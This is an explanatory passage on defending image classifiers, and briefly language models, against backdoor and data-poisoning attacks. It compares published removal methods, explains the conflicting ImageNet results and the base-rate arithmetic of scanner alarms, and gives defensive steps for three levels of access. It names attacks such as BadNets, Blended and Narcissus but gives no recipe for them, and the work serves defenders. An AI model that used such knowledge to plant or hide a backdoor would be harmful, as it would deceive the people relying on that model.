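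The second study, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), covered only removal. It tested 16 methods in 122,236 experiments. Eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poisoning rates gave 288 attack scenarios. In each scenario the defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, with ten random draws for each amount. Most of the newer methods did not do substantially better than two early ones, either on average or in consistency. The study tested Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10, because that method's running time grows with the number of classes.

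Neither study included LMR, the few-sample method from 2026.

### Why two papers disagree about ImageNet

Abad and colleagues report that NAD and I-BAU reduce an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to chance or close to it. In their paper on LMR, Yang and colleagues report that both methods keep an accuracy of about 79% on "ImageNet". Most of the conflict arises because Yang and colleagues used only 12 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. According to their supplement, the full dataset would have taken too much computing, so they drew the 12 at random.

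| | Abad and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 12 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Networks | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121, vision transformer | ResNet-34 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% to 20% | 10% |
| NAD, accuracy / attack success | 0.1 / 43 to 50 | 79.2 / 6.0 |
| I-BAU, accuracy / attack success | 1.0 to 2.1 / 0.1 to 4.4 | 79.5 / 30.7 |

Telling 12 kinds of object apart is a much easier task, and the undefended networks in Yang and colleagues' test had an accuracy of 82.5%. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, but they do not establish which difference caused the collapse. NAD's default settings are a likely cause, since its starting learning rate of 0.1 was chosen for small networks on CIFAR-10, and a rate that high can ruin a large pretrained network. A defender would notice the damage at once from clean accuracy and could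 try a lower rate. Abad and colleagues' result is good evidence against using NAD's defaults on ImageNet-1K, but a tuned version might do better.

NAD's 50% attack success rate in the larger test is also misleading. A network that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise. NAD averaged 42.9% (three sevenths) at one of the four poisoning rates and 50% at the other three, as a handful of such networks would.

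I-BAU's average on the 12 classes also combines very different results. It lowered the success rate of BadNets to 0.7% but left Blended at 90.4%. The largest published test of LMR has 100 classes, so there is no direct evidence that it would work on a 1,000-class model.

### What an alarm is worth

Should a defender scan models and repair only the suspicious ones, or repair them all? The answer depends heavily on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose that one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

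| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $s$ the share of those that the scanner catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$\Pr[\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}] = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

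If one model in ten had a backdoor, 67% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be correct for a model from a source with a bad record than for one from a reputable publisher.

If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Published tests are far smaller. The main test of Microsoft's language-model scanner included 13 clean models. Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a third scanner on ten poisoned models, a test that can reveal missed backdoors but not false alarms. The scanners found successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus.

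A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 250 of the false ones, so roughly one confirmed alarm in four would be right. In practice, a natural trojan could easily cause false alarms in both.

The scan is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, because an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.8%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.01%.

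### Repairing every model

A defender who repairs every model cannot miss a backdoored one, but the repair can still fail. Suppose it fails on 10% of backdoored models. In the example above, scanning first would leave 19 working backdoors, ten that the scanner missed and nine that survived repair. Repairing everything would leave ten, which is nine fewer, but the defender would have to repair almost 95,000 more clean models, or about 10,500 for each additional backdoor removed. If one model in ten had a backdoor, the defender would have to repair 95 more clean models for each additional backdoor removed.

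The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let $k$ be the cost of scanning a model, $c$ the cost of repairing one (including the lost accuracy), $H$ the harm from a backdoor that stays in use, $r$ the share of repairs that fail and $\varphi$ the share of models that the scanner flags. Repairing everything is the cheaper policy when

$$(1-\varphi)\,c \;<\; k + \pi(1-s)(1-r)H$$

The left side is the cost of repairing the models that a scan would have let through. The right side is the cost saved by not scanning, plus the harm from backdoors that the scan would have missed but the repair would have removed.

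With $k = \$1$, $H = \$100{,}000$ and the rates above, the right side is \$10. If a repair costs \$20, the left side is about \$19, so the defender should scan first. If a repair costs \$5, the left side is \$4.75, so repairing everything is cheaper.

The lost accuracy is usually the largest part of $c$, and it varies widely between tasks. NAD and I-BAU reduce the accuracy of clean networks far more in Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 than in Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. If backdoors are rare, a company that applied I-BAU with its default settings to every network it downloaded could do more harm than the attacks it was trying to prevent.

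### How a cheap repair with few samples shifts the choice

LMR could reduce the time and data needed for repair. At 22 seconds per model, repairing 100,000 models on one graphics card would take about 26 days. Scanning each model for ten minutes, the limit in one TrojAI round, would take almost two years on the same card. When repair is faster than scanning, scanning first no longer saves computing time. Because LMR needs only ten clean images, it also makes repair possible for users who cannot collect a larger set.

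The effect on accuracy is less certain. LMR lowered average accuracy by about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on the 12 ImageNet classes, but all of those networks had backdoors. A policy of repairing every model would apply LMR almost entirely to clean models, and in each of these it would suppress a harmless class and then have to restore it.

A defence's settings can also affect clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues varied the weight of the suppression loss between 0.5 and 3, the attack success rate stayed below 0.4%, but clean accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 94.4%. A defender with 500 images would notice a ten-point drop, but one with only ten images probably would not, and could apply the damaging setting to every model. Defenders can reduce this risk by choosing the settings on a trusted model that has the same architecture and plenty of test data.

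If a repair takes little compute, the defender can apply it first and scan the model afterwards as a check. Scanning first is still useful if the defender would discard a suspicious model, warn other users, or choose a different repair depending on the result.

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, run-time filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring for unusual behaviour, rather than rely on any single safeguard. Defenders' options depend on their access.

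### Case 1: training on scraped data

Someone who collects images from the web and trains their own classifier has the most options. The strongest defences in this case are filtering the data and using training methods that hold back suspicious examples, because the defender can remove poison before it affects the final weights.

1. Record the source of every image, and set aside a test set from somewhere the attacker could not reach. Compare the size of each class with what the sources should have provided.
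2. Filter the data. HARVEY has strong published results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For a dataset as large as ImageNet-1K, Meta-Sift is worth trying first, with a check on accuracy.
3. Train a new network on the remaining images, starting from random weights or from a trusted pretrained model.
4. Scan the finished network. If the scan finds a trigger, search the training images for it, remove those images and train again.
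5. Add a run-time filter if strangers can submit inputs and the service can tolerate false alarms.

The main remaining risk is a small number of poisoned images that blend in with clean ones, as in Narcissus and the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues. A vote-based certificate can cover a handful of poisoned images, but using one lowers accuracy considerably.

Retraining is usually better than repairing the weights in this case, because the defender already has the data and the training code. Repair makes sense when a training run is too expensive to repeat. The defender should also train a network on trusted data alone and compare its test accuracy with that of the network trained with the scraped images. If the scraped images add only a percentage point or two, they may not be worth the risk.

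### Case 2: downloading weights with 10 to 500 clean images

This situation is common. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights for training. Without the training data, removal is the strongest family of defences available, and a larger clean set lets the defender check more of the result.

| Clean images | How to divide them | Margin of error at 90% accuracy |
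|---|---|---|
| 10 | All for the repair | No useful measurement |
| 100 | 50 for the repair, 50 for testing | About 8 points |
| 500 | 200 for the repair, 300 for testing | About 3 points |

The order of steps is then:

1. Look for an equivalent model from a publisher with a good record, and check that the downloaded file matches the published checksum.
2. Collect clean images of every class from somewhere other than the model's supplier, and look at each one.
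3. With 100 images or more, run a scan and note which classes look suspicious. With ten, go straight to the repair, since a clean scan would not be reassuring enough to skip it.
4. Repair the model. LMR has the best published results with very few images, provided that the backdoor has a single target class. If the scan points to several targets, RNP is a better choice, but it typically needs about 500 images.
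5. Compress or adapt the model as planned, then test it in that form with newly reconstructed triggers.

For a language model, the defender could use Microsoft's scanner in step 3 and CROW in step 4.

The main remaining risks are that the attacker designed the backdoor to survive the repair, and that later training on untrusted data restores a suppressed backdoor. With ten images, the defender may also miss a drop in clean accuracy.

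A model from a trusted source is better whenever a good enough one is available. A defender with 500 images can also take a general-purpose network from such a source and train only a new final layer. If the original training set is public, training from scratch may take less time than a careful repair. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about half an hour. Training from scratch is rarely an option for a large language model.

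### Case 3: using a model only through queries

A customer who can only send inputs and read answers can test the model before signing a contract and check inputs afterwards. Run-time detection is the strongest type of defence available to this customer, but its protection is limited. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate with SCALE-UP was still between 49% and 84%, depending on the poisoning rate.

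1. Ask the provider where the training data and starting weights came from, and who has tested the model for backdoors.
2. Run a query-based scan, such as the one in *Prompting the Unseen*, and measure accuracy on the customer's own data.
3. Put a filter in front of the service. STRIP requires class probabilities, while SCALE-UP works with labels alone. Set the threshold on the customer's own clean inputs, since the defaults can reject far too many.
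4. Send important inputs to a second model from an unrelated provider, and have a person review any disagreement.
5. Repeat the tests regularly, because the provider can replace the model without notice.

These checks require extra queries for each input. SCALE-UP with five brightness factors needs six in total, and STRIP with 100 blends needs 101. Comparing the output with a second model's adds only one query, but reviewers have to examine the disagreements. If both models are 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, they will disagree on almost 10% of inputs. The comparison can also fail if the two providers built on the same pretrained network, because both models could then contain the same backdoor.

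The customer cannot rule out a backdoor however many queries they send. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction defeats every efficient test that relies on queries, and much simpler triggers may escape existing filters. When a wrong answer could injure someone or cost a lot of money, the customer should insist on access to the weights or train their own model.
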